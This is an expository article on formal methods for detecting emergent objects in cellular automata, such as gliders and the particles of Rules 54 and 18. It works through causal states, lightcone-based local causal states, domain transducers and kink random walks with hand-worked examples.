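# Formal methods for detecting emergent objects whose parts keep changing

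## The problem and the basic tools

A glider is a small pattern that travels across the board in the Game of Life, a mathematical game that John Conway devised in 1970. The board is an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead, and all the cells change together in discrete steps. A live cell with two or three live cells among its eight neighbours stays live. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. Every other cell is dead at the next step. A glider has five live cells. On an otherwise empty board, it takes three other shapes and then, at the fourth step, returns to its original shape one cell further along a diagonal.

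Suppose the glider's live cells start at (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2), counting columns from the left and rows from the top. Four steps later, the live cells are (2,1), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3). Only (2,1) is in both lists, and after eight steps the glider occupies none of the cells it started from. The cells never move. They are the low-level variables, the basic quantities used to describe this world. The glider's substrate, the particular cells that make it up at a given time, keeps changing while the glider persists, so the glider can't be identified with any fixed set of cells. Waves, flames, storms and living bodies also persist while the matter that composes them changes.

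Such objects raise two questions. The first is how to define an object whose substrate keeps changing, with enough precision that a computer could find it in a record of the low-level variables. The second is whether a goal could refer to the object through that definition. If an artificial agent had the goal of protecting five particular cells, eight steps later it would be guarding an empty patch of board, because the object the goal was meant to refer to would have moved.

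### Cellular automata and rule numbers

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change in discrete steps by the same local rule. The simplest kind, the elementary cellular automata, have a single row of cells with values 0 and 1, and each cell's next value depends on its own present value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three binary cells can form eight patterns, so the whole rule fits in a lookup table with eight entries. To number the rule, one lists the patterns in order from 111 down to 000, reads the eight outputs as a binary number and converts it to decimal. Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, take Rule 172 as their example:

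| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of centre | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs form the binary number 10101100, which is 128 + 32 + 8 + 4 = 172. A cell keeps its value if its left neighbour is 0, and copies its right neighbour if its left neighbour is 1. Eight binary outputs allow 256 rules, or 88 if rules that differ only by a mirror reflection, an exchange of 0s and 1s, or both are counted as one. The table for the Game of Life has 512 entries, because a cell and its eight neighbours have nine binary values.

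A spacetime field records the state of every cell at every time. For an elementary automaton, it is a two-dimensional picture in which each row shows one time step, with later rows below earlier ones. A moving object appears as a slanted track.

The lookup table and starting row determine everything that happens on the grid, but no entry in the table corresponds to a glider. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes equations govern a fluid's flow at every instant, but, as Crutchfield (2017) notes in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, they do not directly describe vortices. Pita (2026) observes in *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata* that four decades of study have produced no general method for deriving a cellular automaton's structures from its lookup table. The established tools start instead from the behavior the rule produces.

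Pita's own method does extract some information about a rule's behaviour from its table. It identifies the local configurations in which two neighbouring cells must update independently of each other. Across the 88 classes of rule, the number of these configurations correlated strongly with the prevalence of stable, independent regions in the rule's behaviour (rank correlation 0.89). However, finding a particular moving object still requires examining the spacetime field.

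### Causal states

Computational mechanics is a theory of structure that starts from behaviour. The "computation" in its name means the storing and transforming of information by a natural process, and the theory has no special connection with computer simulation. According to James Crutchfield, it grew out of research on turbulence and chaos. Around 1980 physicists learned to reconstruct the geometry of a chaotic system from a single series of measurements, and by 1987 they could estimate equations of motion from such a series. The estimates failed badly when the investigator chose the wrong mathematical form for the equations, and the investigator could not tell from the failure which form would be better. In 1989 Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed determining the form from the data, by building the model's states out of predictions. Crutchfield and Hanson applied the approach to cellular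 automata. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield later published proofs that the states are optimal, and Shalizi extended the proofs to fields spread out in space.

Crutchfield wrote his history partly to answer a critique of the statistical estimation in the 1989 and 1990 papers. His main reply was that later methods had made the complaints moot. The optimality proofs assume the probabilities are known, so they do not depend on the early estimation methods.

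The central definition is short. Take a process that produces a sequence of symbols, and cut the sequence at the present moment into a past and a future. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same distribution over futures:

past₁ ~ past₂ exactly when Pr(future | past₁) = Pr(future | past₂)

Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for continuations of every length, and a causal state is a class of equivalent pasts. Each new symbol lengthens the past. The current state and the new symbol determine the next state, which may be the same as the current one. A process's ε-machine consists of its causal states and the transitions between them, each transition labeled with its symbol and probability.

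*What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (Aguilar, 2026) applies the same definition to rows of spins, which are tiny magnets that point up or down. These models have no time, so the "past" of a site is everything to its left. Aguilar defines a pattern as a set of pasts that lead to the same futures, and argues that without some such definition physics lacks a general measure of pattern. Magnetization is not enough, because it is zero both for a material with disordered spins and for one whose spins alternate. The number of causal states distinguishes the two. A row of independent random spins has one causal state, since the spins to the left don't help predict those to the right, and a strictly alternating row has two.

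### A process worked by hand

The Golden Mean Process generates binary sequences in which two 1s never occur in a row, and in which 0 and 1 are equally likely after a 0. *The Elusive Present* (2015) uses the process in this form. There are 2, 3, 5 and 8 allowed sequences of lengths one to four, and the ratio of successive counts tends to the golden mean.

Finding the ε-machine means grouping together the pasts that give the same probabilities for what follows. The next symbol depends only on the last one. It must be 0 after a 1, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a 0. There are therefore two causal states, A for pasts that end in 0 and B for pasts that end in 1. They are distinct because they give different probabilities for the next two symbols. The probabilities of 00, 01 and 10 are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 from A, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 from B.

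The transitions follow directly:

- from A, a 0 with probability 1/2, returning to A
- from A, a 1 with probability 1/2, going to B
- from B, a 0 with probability 1, going to A

The process can reach B only from A, and half the steps out of A go to B, so it is in B half as often as in A. The long-run probabilities are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give the information measures for the same process with 0s and 1s exchanged. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states, or the average information needed to specify the current state, and here it is about 0.918 bits. The randomness is 2/3 of a bit per symbol, since the process tosses a fair coin two-thirds of the time. The past and future share only about 0.25 bits, but an observer must keep track of much more than that to predict as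 well as possible.

In this example the causal state is the last symbol, but that isn't true in general. The Even Process, another of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, allows 1s only in unbroken runs of even length. An observer who sees a 1 needs to know whether the current run is odd or even so far, and the run may have started arbitrarily long ago, so no fixed window of recent symbols is enough. Yet the process again has just two causal states, and its ε-machine differs from the one above only in that the transition from B back to A produces a 1 instead of a 0. The symbol 1 occurs in both states, so classifying moments by how they look would lump together cases that classifying by what they predict keeps apart.

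### The minimality theorem

A sufficient statistic for the future is any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. It is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, so it contains no needless distinctions. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal states are the unique minimal sufficient statistic for prediction.

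Causal states are sufficient by definition, because all the pasts in one state give the same forecast. To show that they are also minimal, suppose another grouping of pasts predicts equally well. If one of its groups mixed pasts from two causal states, the forecast for that group would blend two different distributions. The blend is more uncertain than the separate distributions are on average, so this grouping would predict worse, contrary to the assumption. Each of its groups must therefore lie inside a single causal state. The grouping can only match the causal states or divide them more finely, so its statistical complexity is at least as large, and is equal only if the two groupings are the same. The one exception is a set of pasts with total probability zero, which another grouping can sort differently without affecting any prediction.

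Causal states are attractive for the problem of moving objects mainly because they are unique. Two investigators who study the same process and require full prediction must arrive at the same states, whatever their prior ideas about its structure. But this guarantee is relative to the recorded variables, because measuring different variables means studying a different process. It also depends on predicting the entire future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that someone who cares only about the next few symbols may be able to use a simpler model by merging causal states that differ only later on.

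The proofs also require exactly known probabilities, discrete symbols and time steps, and statistics that do not change over time. The process must be a pure time series, with no extent in space, so the proofs do not apply directly to gliders.

### Lightcones and local causal states

A grid can be turned into a time series by treating each complete configuration as a single symbol, but the resulting global ε-machine, though well defined, is useless in practice. A row of 100 binary cells has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, more than 10³⁰. Estimating what follows a given past requires many observations of that past, and Shalizi (2003) observes in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* that on a large enough grid, no configuration repeats in a data set of reasonable size. Modelling each cell's history separately is feasible but ignores the influence of neighbouring cells.

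The way out is that influence travels at a finite speed. In an elementary cellular automaton nothing can affect a cell more than one place away in one step. So for any point, with position r and time t, there is a limited region of spacetime that could have influenced it and a limited region that it could influence. These are its past and future lightcones, a name borrowed from relativity purely by analogy. With c for the maximum speed:

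- the past lightcone of (r, t) contains all points (r′, t′) with t′ ≤ t and |r′ − r| ≤ c(t − t′)
- the future lightcone of (r, t) contains all points (r′, t′) with t′ > t and |r′ − r| ≤ c(t′ − t)

The present point belongs to its own past lightcone. In an elementary automaton, a past lightcone that reaches back two steps has 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 cells, and a future lightcone of the same depth has 3 + 5 = 8.

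Local causal states use the earlier definition, with lightcones in place of whole histories. Two past lightcones are equivalent if they give the same distribution over future lightcones, and a local causal state is a class of equivalent past lightcones. The future lightcone can be uncertain even when the rule is deterministic, because it also depends on cells just outside the past lightcone, whose values the observer does not know.

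A record of 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps contains about a million past lightcones of depth two. At most 32 different ones can occur, because the five oldest cells in each lightcone determine the other four through the rule.

Shalizi proved that local causal states are again sufficient, minimal and unique, here for predicting a point's future lightcone. He also showed that using local states loses no predictive power, because the local causal states of all the points at one time are together enough to predict the whole field optimally. The argument starts with two neighbouring points. No influence can travel outside the lightcones, so anything in the points' combined past that affects their combined future must act through the state of one point or the other. Once both states are known, the combined past therefore adds nothing to a prediction of the combined future. Adding points one at a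 time extends this result to the whole grid.

### Labelling a spacetime field

Rupe and Crutchfield turn the definition into a procedure, which they call causal state filtering. For every point of the spacetime field:

1. Read off the point's past lightcone.
2. Form the distribution over future lightcones that goes with it.
3. Identify the local causal state that has this distribution.
4. Write the label of that state at the point.

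The result is a second field of the same size, with a state label in place of each cell's value. The labels are only names, so state 7 is not greater than state 3.

With real data, one must cut the lightcones off at some depth and estimate the distributions by counting. Two estimates will rarely match exactly, even when the true distributions do. Shalizi therefore takes the observed past lightcones in random order and compares each with the groups formed so far. A lightcone joins a group if a standard significance test finds no difference between them, and starts a new group if it matches none. With enough data, the groups converge on the true states, provided that the lightcones are deep enough and the assumed speed is not too low. Setting either too high does no harm with unlimited data, but the number of different lightcones grows quickly with depth, and so does the amount of data needed.

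The lightcone definition also suits moving objects better than the global ε-machine does. Two boards with the same glider, one on the left and one on the right, have different futures, so they belong to different global causal states, and nothing in those states marks the glider as common to both. If the same rule holds everywhere, local causal states don't depend on coordinates. When a glider reappears one cell along the diagonal, its labels reappear there too, on cells that had other labels before. Two gliders far apart on one board also get the same labels, so the labels alone identify only a kind of object, and an observer has to follow a glider's track to single it out. Rupe and Crutchfield use this field of labels to define an object as a localized, persistent departure (a "coherent structure") from a background whose labels repeat regularly in space and time (a "domain").

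### "Causal" means predictive

Shalizi and Crutchfield use the word "causal" in these terms in what they call an extremely weak sense. They trace it to David Hume, for whom causation meant that one kind of event regularly follows another, but they require only that a cause determine the probabilities of what comes next. *Software in the natural world* (2024) recommends a similarly weak reading when the observer sees only part of a system. In that case, one thing "causes" another in the sense of Granger causality, meaning that the first helps to predict the second.

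Predicting what a system will do is different from knowing what would happen if someone intervened in it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, so pasts with a falling barometer may well belong to a different causal state from pasts with a steady one, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. Shalizi noted in 2003 that local causal states make past and future independent of each other, which every account of causation requires, but that it was an open question when, if ever, they also support conclusions about interventions. An automaton's lookup table does determine what happens when someone changes a cell, and Pita treats this as a separate, interventionist sense of "causal" that complements the predictive one.

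An agent that located a glider by its local causal states would thus know what to expect of the glider as long as nobody interfered. It would need to know the cellular automaton's rule, or run experiments, to work out how its own actions would affect the glider.

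## Rule 54: particles moving through a repeating background

A glider in the Game of Life crosses an empty board, so every live cell belongs to some object. In many other cellular automata, a pattern fills the space between objects, and an observer has to identify that pattern before picking out the objects. Rule 54, an elementary cellular automaton, is the standard test case. From a random starting row, it soon develops a simple repeating background with a few kinds of particle moving across it.

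In *A Language for Particle Interactions in Rule 54 and Other Cellular Automata*, Redeker (2010) summarises the lookup table by saying that a cell's next value is 1 if its neighbourhood contains at least one 1 and no two 1s touch. The neighbourhoods 001, 010, 100 and 101 therefore give 1, and the other four give 0.

### The background by hand

Take an endless row that repeats the block 0001. The first cell of each block has the previous block's 1 on its left and a 0 on its right. Its neighbourhood is 100, so it becomes 1. The second cell has the neighbourhood 000 and stays 0, the third has 001 and becomes 1, and the fourth has 010 and stays 1. The block is now 1011. Further steps give:

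| Step | Repeating block |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 |
| 1 | 1011 |
| 2 | 0100 |
| 3 | 1110 |
| 4 | 0001 |

After two steps the row again has a single 1 in every four cells, but shifted two cells to the side. After four steps the pattern is back where it started. Rupe and Crutchfield call the two-step interval the recurrence time and the four-step interval the temporal period.

A row consists entirely of this background if and only if every group of four adjacent cells contains an odd number of 1s. Two groups that start one cell apart share three cells, so if both counts are odd, the two unshared cells must be equal. The row therefore repeats every four cells, and a block with one or three 1s is a shifted copy of 0001 or 1110.

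### Domains as sets of rows

The test works only for Rule 54. Hanson and Crutchfield's *The Attractor-Basin Portrait of a Cellular Automaton* gives a general definition of a domain and a general way to check it. It defines a domain as a set of rows that maps onto itself when the rule is applied some fixed number of times, and also when every row is shifted sideways by some fixed distance. Rule 54's domain contains eight rows, the four shifted copies of the row that repeats 0001 and the four of the row that repeats 1110. These two groups are the domain's phases, A for 0001 and B for 1110, and at each step the rule turns a row in one phase into a row in the other.

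One can check eight rows by hand, but some domains, including those whose rows look random, contain infinitely many. Hanson and Crutchfield therefore evolve a description of the whole set, in the form of a finite-state machine. This is a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled 0 or 1. The labels along every path form an allowed row. For phase A, the machine is a ring of four states with arrows labelled 0, 0, 0 and 1.

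The check has four steps:

1. Write the cellular automaton's rule as a second machine, which reads a row from left to right, stores the last two cells, and outputs a new value for the middle cell whenever it reads a third.
2. Feed every path of the first machine through the second. The result is a machine for the set of all rows that can occur one step later.
3. Merge states until the machine has as few as possible.
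4. Repeat, and compare the result with the original machine.

The comparison is exact because two minimal machines have the same diagram only if they describe the same set. Under Rule 54, the ring that spells 0001 becomes a ring that spells 1011. The next step produces a ring that spells 0100, which is the first ring read from a different starting state, so the recurrence time is two.

In *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield express spatial uniformity as the requirement that the diagram have a path from every state to every other. Without this requirement, a set could qualify even if its rows repeated 0001 up to some point and 1110 after it, which would be two backgrounds with a boundary between them.

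No general procedure solves for the sets that a rule maps onto themselves, so investigators guess a candidate and use the method to check it. They can automate the guessing by listing machines in order of size and testing each.

### Marking the cells that depart from the domain

Once the domain is known, Hanson and Crutchfield build another machine, the domain transducer, which reads a row and writes a label for every cell. The label gives either the cell's place in the domain or how it breaks the pattern. In Rule 54's domain, any four adjacent cells contain an odd number of 1s, so a simple version of the transducer can mark each group of four that contains an even number.

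The following rows start with phase A on the left and phase B on the right. Each has exactly one even group.

| Step | Cells 1 to 16 | Even group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `0001 0001 1101 1101` | cells 6–9 |
| 1 | `1011 1010 0010 0010` | cells 5–8 |
| 2 | `0100 0111 0111 0111` | cells 4–7 |
| 3 | `1110 1000 1000 1000` | cells 3–6 |
| 4 | `0001 1101 1101 1101` | cells 2–5 |

The even group moves one cell to the left at every step. After two steps the whole arrangement returns to its original form, two cells further left, and after four steps the group occupies none of its original cells. This is one of Rule 54's particles, and it's hard to see in the raw rows because it consists only of a mismatch between two stretches of background that are out of phase.

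A transducer that reads in one direction can register a violation only when it reaches a cell that breaks the pattern, so it may miss the part of the particle it has already passed. Rupe and Crutchfield found that a left-to-right scan covers only about half the width of a typical particle, and they combined scans in both directions to recover the rest. Exact marking can require unlimited memory, though a finite machine usually comes close.

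### Finding the domain from data alone

The machine method requires the rule that generates the field, and some fields have no such rule. If an observer sees an elementary automaton only through a second lookup table, which translates each neighbourhood into a new symbol, there may be no cellular automaton with a finite neighbourhood that could generate the recorded field. Rupe and Crutchfield therefore give a second definition of a domain, which uses only the spacetime field.

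Causal state filtering labels each point with its local causal state. A region is a domain if these labels repeat in both time and space, so that shifting them by some fixed number of time steps leaves them unchanged, as does shifting them by some fixed number of cells. The cell values need not repeat, though in Rule 54 they do.

A Rule 54 field generated from a pure background row, analyzed with lightcones three steps deep, had eight local causal states. The row of labels repeated ABCD at one time step and EFGH at the next, and the two tilings kept alternating. Each label returned to the same cell after four steps, so the temporal period was four. The spatial period was also four, and the recurrence time was two. All three values matched the machine description, and each of the eight labels corresponded to one state in the two rings. The three 0s in the block 0001 received different labels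 because they occupy different places in the pattern and so have different futures.

The agreement has been observed but not proved. Rupe and Crutchfield write that there is "as yet no theoretical justification" for assuming that the two definitions give the same periods. They tested the match by taking a row from each domain the older method had found, running the rule and labelling the result. The periods matched in every case. Rule 110, for example, has a domain whose labels repeat every 14 cells and every seven steps. However, this test begins with known domains, so it can't show whether the labels would also pick out regions that the machine method rejects. From random starting rows, the two methods found the same particles in Rule 54 but often disagreed about individual cells at the edges.

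### What counts as a coherent structure

Rupe and Crutchfield define a coherent structure as a connected region of the spacetime field that lies outside the domain and meets two conditions.

The first is spatial locality. At time t the structure occupies the cells from i to j if cells i and j carry non-domain labels and cells i − 1 and j + 1 carry domain labels. Some cells between i and j may also carry domain labels.

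The second is persistence while moving. If the structure occupies the region R(t) at time t, then at time t + 1 there must be another localized, connected region R(t+1) of non-domain labels, lying within the one-step future lightcone of R(t). The preprint of January 2018 then spells out the lightcone requirement in a formula:

for every pair of cells r in R(t) and r′ in R(t+1), |r′ − r| ≤ c

In an elementary automaton the maximum speed, c, is one cell per step. Taken literally, the formula rules out almost everything it is meant to describe. Suppose a structure stays on cells 1, 2 and 3. Cell 1 at time t and cell 3 at time t + 1 are a pair of the required kind, but they are two cells apart, so the structure fails. A stationary structure can therefore be at most two cells wide. Even if a structure moves, its widths in two successive rows can add up to at most four. The particle in the table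 above, which is Rupe and Crutchfield's own example, has a period of two steps. They report that it contains eight different local causal states, so its widths in two successive rows add up to at least eight, and it fails their condition as printed.

The sentence before the formula shows what they must have meant. A region lies within the future lightcone of R(t) if each of its cells can be reached from somewhere in R(t):

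for every cell r′ in R(t+1), there is at least one cell r in R(t) with |r′ − r| ≤ c

Under this reading, a structure of any width can stand still, move at up to c cells per step, or grow by up to c cells on each side. This reading also fits their later remark that the speed of influence limits how fast a structure can grow. The error is therefore in one quantifier, not in the underlying idea, but a program written from the printed formula would discard all four of Rule 54's particles.

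For particles found with the domain transducer, Rupe and Crutchfield require only that the regions at successive steps share at least one cell, a condition they call less strict. For wide structures it is less strict than the printed formula, but a structure one cell wide that moves one cell per step never overlaps its previous position, so it would pass the lightcone test and fail the overlap test.

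Both versions of persistence allow an object's substrate to change completely. The object persists as an unbroken track of departures from the domain, each within range of the one before.

### The particles and a collision

Hanson and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics of Cellular Automata*, worked out Rule 54's domain, particles and interactions in detail. There are four common particles:

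| Particle | Motion | Period | Information stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | stationary | 4 steps | 2 bits |
| β | stationary | 4 steps | 2 bits |
| γ⁺ | one cell right per step | 2 steps | 1 bit |
| γ⁻ | one cell left per step | 2 steps | 1 bit |

The γ⁻ is the particle in the earlier table, and the γ⁺ is its mirror image. The last column uses a measure from Hordijk and colleagues, who treat a particle as having an internal clock. A particle that cycles through P equally likely phases stores log₂ P bits, which it carries into any collision. A particle can look the same at every step while the domain on either side of it alternates, so Hordijk and colleagues count the steps until the domain transducer repeats its sequence of states. They cite the γ particles of Rule 54 as the simple case that makes this necessary.

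When a γ⁺ meets a γ⁻, the two form a β. In the rows below, the γ⁺ comes from the left and the γ⁻ from the right.

| Step | Cells 1 to 17 | Even groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `01000101110100010` | cells 5–8 and 10–13 |
| 1 | `11101110001110111` | cells 6–9 and 9–12 |
| 2 | `00010001010001000` | cells 7–10 and 8–11 |
| 3 | `10111011111011101` | cells 7–10 and 8–11 |
| 4 | `01000100000100010` | cells 7–10 and 8–11 |
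| 5 | `11101110001110111` | cells 6–9 and 9–12 |

The two even groups close in on each other by two cells per step until step 2. They then stay side by side for two more steps, move slightly apart and start again, whereas they would separate after step 2 if the particles passed through each other. Row 5 is the same as row 1, so the four-step cycle repeats as long as nothing else arrives. Every two steps, the domain between the γs loses one block of four cells, so every head-on collision reaches the same final rows, whatever the starting distance.

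Rupe and Crutchfield describe the β as a bound state of two γs. They noticed that some of the γs' local causal states reappear inside the β in the same arrangement, and that several rows of the β contain domain labels of the opposite phase to the domain outside. The raw cells in row 1 also show both phases. The surrounding cells are in phase B, with three 1s in every four cells, but the groups 1000 and 0001 at the centre belong to phase A. The β still contains a small part of the background that lay between the two γs before they met.

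Redeker calculated every collision between two of the four particles and found that none produces a fifth kind of particle. Other researchers have observed more complex particles in Rule 54, so these must come from starting conditions or from collisions of three or more particles.

### Can the particles be predicted in their own terms?

A physicist who knows the masses and velocities of two billiard balls can predict their collision without tracking any atoms. The catalogue suggests that Rule 54's particles might be predictable in the same way, and *Software in the natural world* provides definitions that make this idea precise. A coarser description, calculated from a low-level system's state at each moment, has information closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the low-level system's entire past does.

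The paper's gas example shows how this can happen. Two connected chambers hold n molecules in total. At each step, one molecule is chosen at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the first chamber holds z molecules, its count falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and otherwise stays the same. The count is informationally closed because these probabilities depend on how many molecules are in the chamber, not on which ones.

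Computational closure is a related condition on ε-machines. It holds when merging states in the low-level system's ε-machine yields the ε-machine of the coarse description. The theory of the upper level is then a simplified version of the theory of the lower one. Rosas and colleagues proved that information closure implies computational closure for any description calculated from the system's present state, but the converse is false. Suppose that at each step the left of two coins takes the value the right coin had, and someone tosses the right coin again. The left coin on its own produces a random sequence with one causal state. Merging all the states of the pair's ε-machine gives the same one-state machine, so the left coin is computationally closed. But the right coin's current value determines the left coin's next value, so the left coin is not informationally closed. Information closure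 is therefore the condition that matters for predicting a level in its own terms.

Closure also doesn't imply an object. In Rule 150, each cell becomes the sum of itself and its two neighbours, with even sums counted as 0 and odd sums as 1. On a ring of cells, every cell enters three of these sums, so the parity of the number of 1s never changes. This parity bit is informationally closed, but it belongs to the whole ring and has no location.

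*Software in the natural world* doesn't discuss Rule 54, but the particle results are relevant to its idea of informational closure. Hanson and Crutchfield derived a deterministic equation of motion for the field of labels that their filter produces, so each row of labels determines the next without reference to the 0s and 1s. Suppose a ring has settled into domain and known particles, and someone records the type, position and phase of every particle. This record also fixes the domain between the particles, so it determines every cell and therefore the whole future. The record is informationally closed, but only because it is a more compact notation for the same row and loses no information.

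A real test of closure would leave something out of the description, most obviously the phases. They make no difference when a γ⁺ meets a γ⁻, since all such collisions give a β, but they may matter for other pairs. Hordijk and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of distinct products a pair of particles can have, and the limit rises with the information the particles store. When a pair has two or more possible products, the phases at impact determine which one forms, so a record without phases could predict the collision only if its earlier states revealed them. The catalogue also doesn't cover the first steps from a random row, before the domain has formed. The evidence therefore supports closure for a settled field described with phases. Whether a coarser description would be closed depends on the collision table's entries for each pair.

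### Working from the lookup table

Besides the lookup table, the transducer and the local causal states need either a guess at the domain or a record of what the rule does. Redeker's method comes closer to deriving the particles from the rule. In this method, a pattern is a sequence of cells that may lie at different times as well as different places. A "reaction" is a step from one pattern to another whose cells are determined by the first. Redeker used these reactions to calculate formulas for the four particles and their collisions, but knew which particles to look for because earlier researchers had identified them in simulations.

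Pita starts from the rule table alone and first compresses it into prime implicants, the most general patterns that still guarantee an output. Rule 54 has six, where "?" marks a cell whose value doesn't matter: 010, ?01 and 10? give 1, and 000, ?11 and 11? give 0. Pita then compares the patterns that apply to two neighbouring cells. Each cell's next value may depend on the present values of both, and Pita calls the cells coupled if both patterns require the present value of the same cell in the pair. The pair and its two outer neighbours form a string of four cells, so there are 16 cases to classify.

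For Rule 54, these definitions make the two middle cells unavoidably independent only in the string 1001. Each middle cell is 0 and has a 1 as its outer neighbor, which is enough to make it become 1, so neither update requires the other middle cell's value. But 1001 contains an even number of 1s, so it never occurs in Rule 54's domain. Pita acknowledges that the method cannot detect this background because it reads one row at a time, while the background alternates between two kinds of row. The method could be extended to several rows, but the number of states would grow exponentially.

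Rule 110 is harder to reconcile with Pita's hypothesis that a rule forms self-sustaining domains only if it has at least one independent string. It has none, yet Rupe and Crutchfield found a domain there with 14 local causal states, and the rule's particles can carry out any computation. Pita also reports a strong correlation, across the 88 classes of rule, between the number of independent strings in the table and how often those strings occur when the rule runs. This correlation is partly built in, because the 22 classes with no such strings must score zero and the nine classes in which all 16 strings qualify must score 100 per cent. The real evidence comes from the remaining 57 classes, and four of these have several such strings in the table that never occur once the rule has settled. The count therefore measures how far a rule lets neighbouring cells update independently, which is a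 different property from having a domain.

The method's clearest success is Rule 18, whose domain has a 0 in every second cell and either value in the cells between. Five of the 16 strings are independent. Pita uses another transducer to chain compatible patterns along the row and looks for chains that can repeat forever while leaving some cells free. Rule 18 has one, which alternates the patterns 1?1 and ?1?. Both patterns give 0, and Pita obtains the domain by writing 0 for each fixed cell and "either value" for each free one. This last step translates the chain rather than applying the rule, which would turn a row of the form 1?1?1? into all 0s. Pita also checked every string of six cells and found that wherever three successive groups of four are independent, the middle group is still independent one step later. This supports the claim that independent regions persist, but the proof that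 Rule 18 preserves this particular domain is still the one Hanson and Crutchfield obtained by evolving machines.

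## Rule 18: objects in a background that looks random

Under Rule 18, a cell becomes 1 if it is now 0 and exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. From a random starting row, the rule produces scattered 1s and blank triangles of many sizes, with no repeating pattern like Rule 54's. Rule 18 still has a domain, and one can check it by hand.

### The hidden alternation

Take a row in which every second cell is 0 and the cells between have arbitrary values a, b, c and so on:

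| Now | 0 | a | 0 | b | 0 | c | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | … | 0 | a ⊕ b | 0 | b ⊕ c | 0 | … |

The value a ⊕ b is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal. The cell that holds b has a 0 on each side, so its neighbourhood is 000 or 010, and both give 0. The 0 between a and b has the neighbourhood a0b, which gives a ⊕ b. The next row therefore has the same form, with the fixed and free cells swapped. Every row of this form also has a predecessor of this form, which one can build by choosing a value for one free cell and working outwards. If a, b and c are independent tosses of a fair coin, so are a ⊕ b and b ⊕ c, and the free cells look random forever.

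On these rows Rule 18 agrees with Rule 90, which adds a cell's two neighbours and counts even sums as 0. Rule 90 is far easier to analyse because it is additive, meaning that adding two rows and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule to each and then adding. On many domains the rule reduces to an additive one in this way, but *Spacetime Symmetries, Invariant Sets, and Additive Subdynamics of Cellular Automata* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2018) gives a counterexample, so additivity can't define a domain.

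The domain is much simpler to describe than the full set of rows Rule 18 can produce. Its machine has two states, whereas Hanson and Crutchfield report that the smallest machine for all the rows possible after three steps has 143, and that the estimate for four steps is more than 20,000.

When Rupe and Crutchfield labelled a field of pure domain, they found two local causal states, which alternate like the squares of a chessboard. State A falls on the fixed cells and state B on the free ones. A free cell gets the label B whether it holds 0 or 1, because its value doesn't help predict its future lightcone. Its value b affects the next row through a ⊕ b and b ⊕ c, where a and c are the nearest free cells on either side. But a and c each depend on at least one cell outside b's past lightcone, so to an observer who knows only that lightcone, both sums are equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever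 b is. The position of the fixed cells does help predict the future, since the three cells below an A will be 0, a random bit and 0, while those below a B will be a random bit, 0 and a random bit.

The labels thus repeat every two cells and every two steps, although the cell values don't. Rupe and Crutchfield call a domain's symmetry explicit if the shifts in space and time that preserve its labels also preserve its cell values, as in Rules 54 and 110, and hidden if those shifts change the values.

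### Kinks and their random walk

In the background, all the 1s in each row lie on alternate cells, so an odd number of 0s separates each 1 from the next. Where the number is even, including zero, the alternation shifts by one cell. Such a stretch, including the 1s at its ends, is the only kind of particle in Rule 18, and *Limit dynamics of elementary cellular automaton 18* (Sabrié and Törmä, 2023) calls it a kink.

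The rows below contain one kink. All the cells outside the table start as 0.

| Step | Cells 1 to 16 | Kink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `0001 0001 1010 0010` | cells 8–9 |
| 1 | `0010 1010 0001 0101` | cells 7–12 |
| 2 | `0100 0001 0010 0000` | cells 8–11 |
| 3 | `1010 0010 1101 0001` | cells 9–10 |
| 4 | `0001 0100 0000 1010` | cells 6–13 |

The two ends of a kink move inwards by one cell per step until they touch. Both 1s then vanish, and a new gap opens that extends on each side to the nearest pair of adjacent 0s. The free cells determine how far away those pairs are. If the first i free cells to the left of the touching 1s and the first j to the right all hold 1, the ends touch again after i + j + 2 steps, j − i cells further right. At step 0 in the table, i is 0 and j is 1, so the ends touch again at step 3, one cell to the right.

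In a random background, the kink's motion looks random because each new meeting depends on coin tosses that did not affect the earlier ones. The numbers i and j each count the heads before the first tail in a series of tosses, so each has mean 1 and variance 2. The kink's displacement between meetings therefore has mean 0 and variance 4, and meetings are four steps apart on average. In the long run, the variance of the kink's total displacement grows by one per step, the same rate as for a walker who moves one cell left or right on each coin toss.

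Hanson and Crutchfield measured the same behaviour in simulations of many rows with one kink each. A random walk spreads as √(2Dt), where t is the number of steps and D is the diffusion constant, which is 1/2 by the coin-toss argument. They found D = 0.506 and an exponent of 0.501 ± 0.004, compared with the 1/2 expected for a random walk. According to Pivato's *Defect Particle Kinematics in One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, the mathematician Douglas Lind conjectured the random walk from Peter Grassberger's observations. Eloranta and Nummelin proved it in *The kink in elementary cellular automation Rule 18 performs a random walk* (1992). Pivato shows that the background determines how a defect can move, from steady travel through random walks to motion complex enough to emulate a Turing machine.

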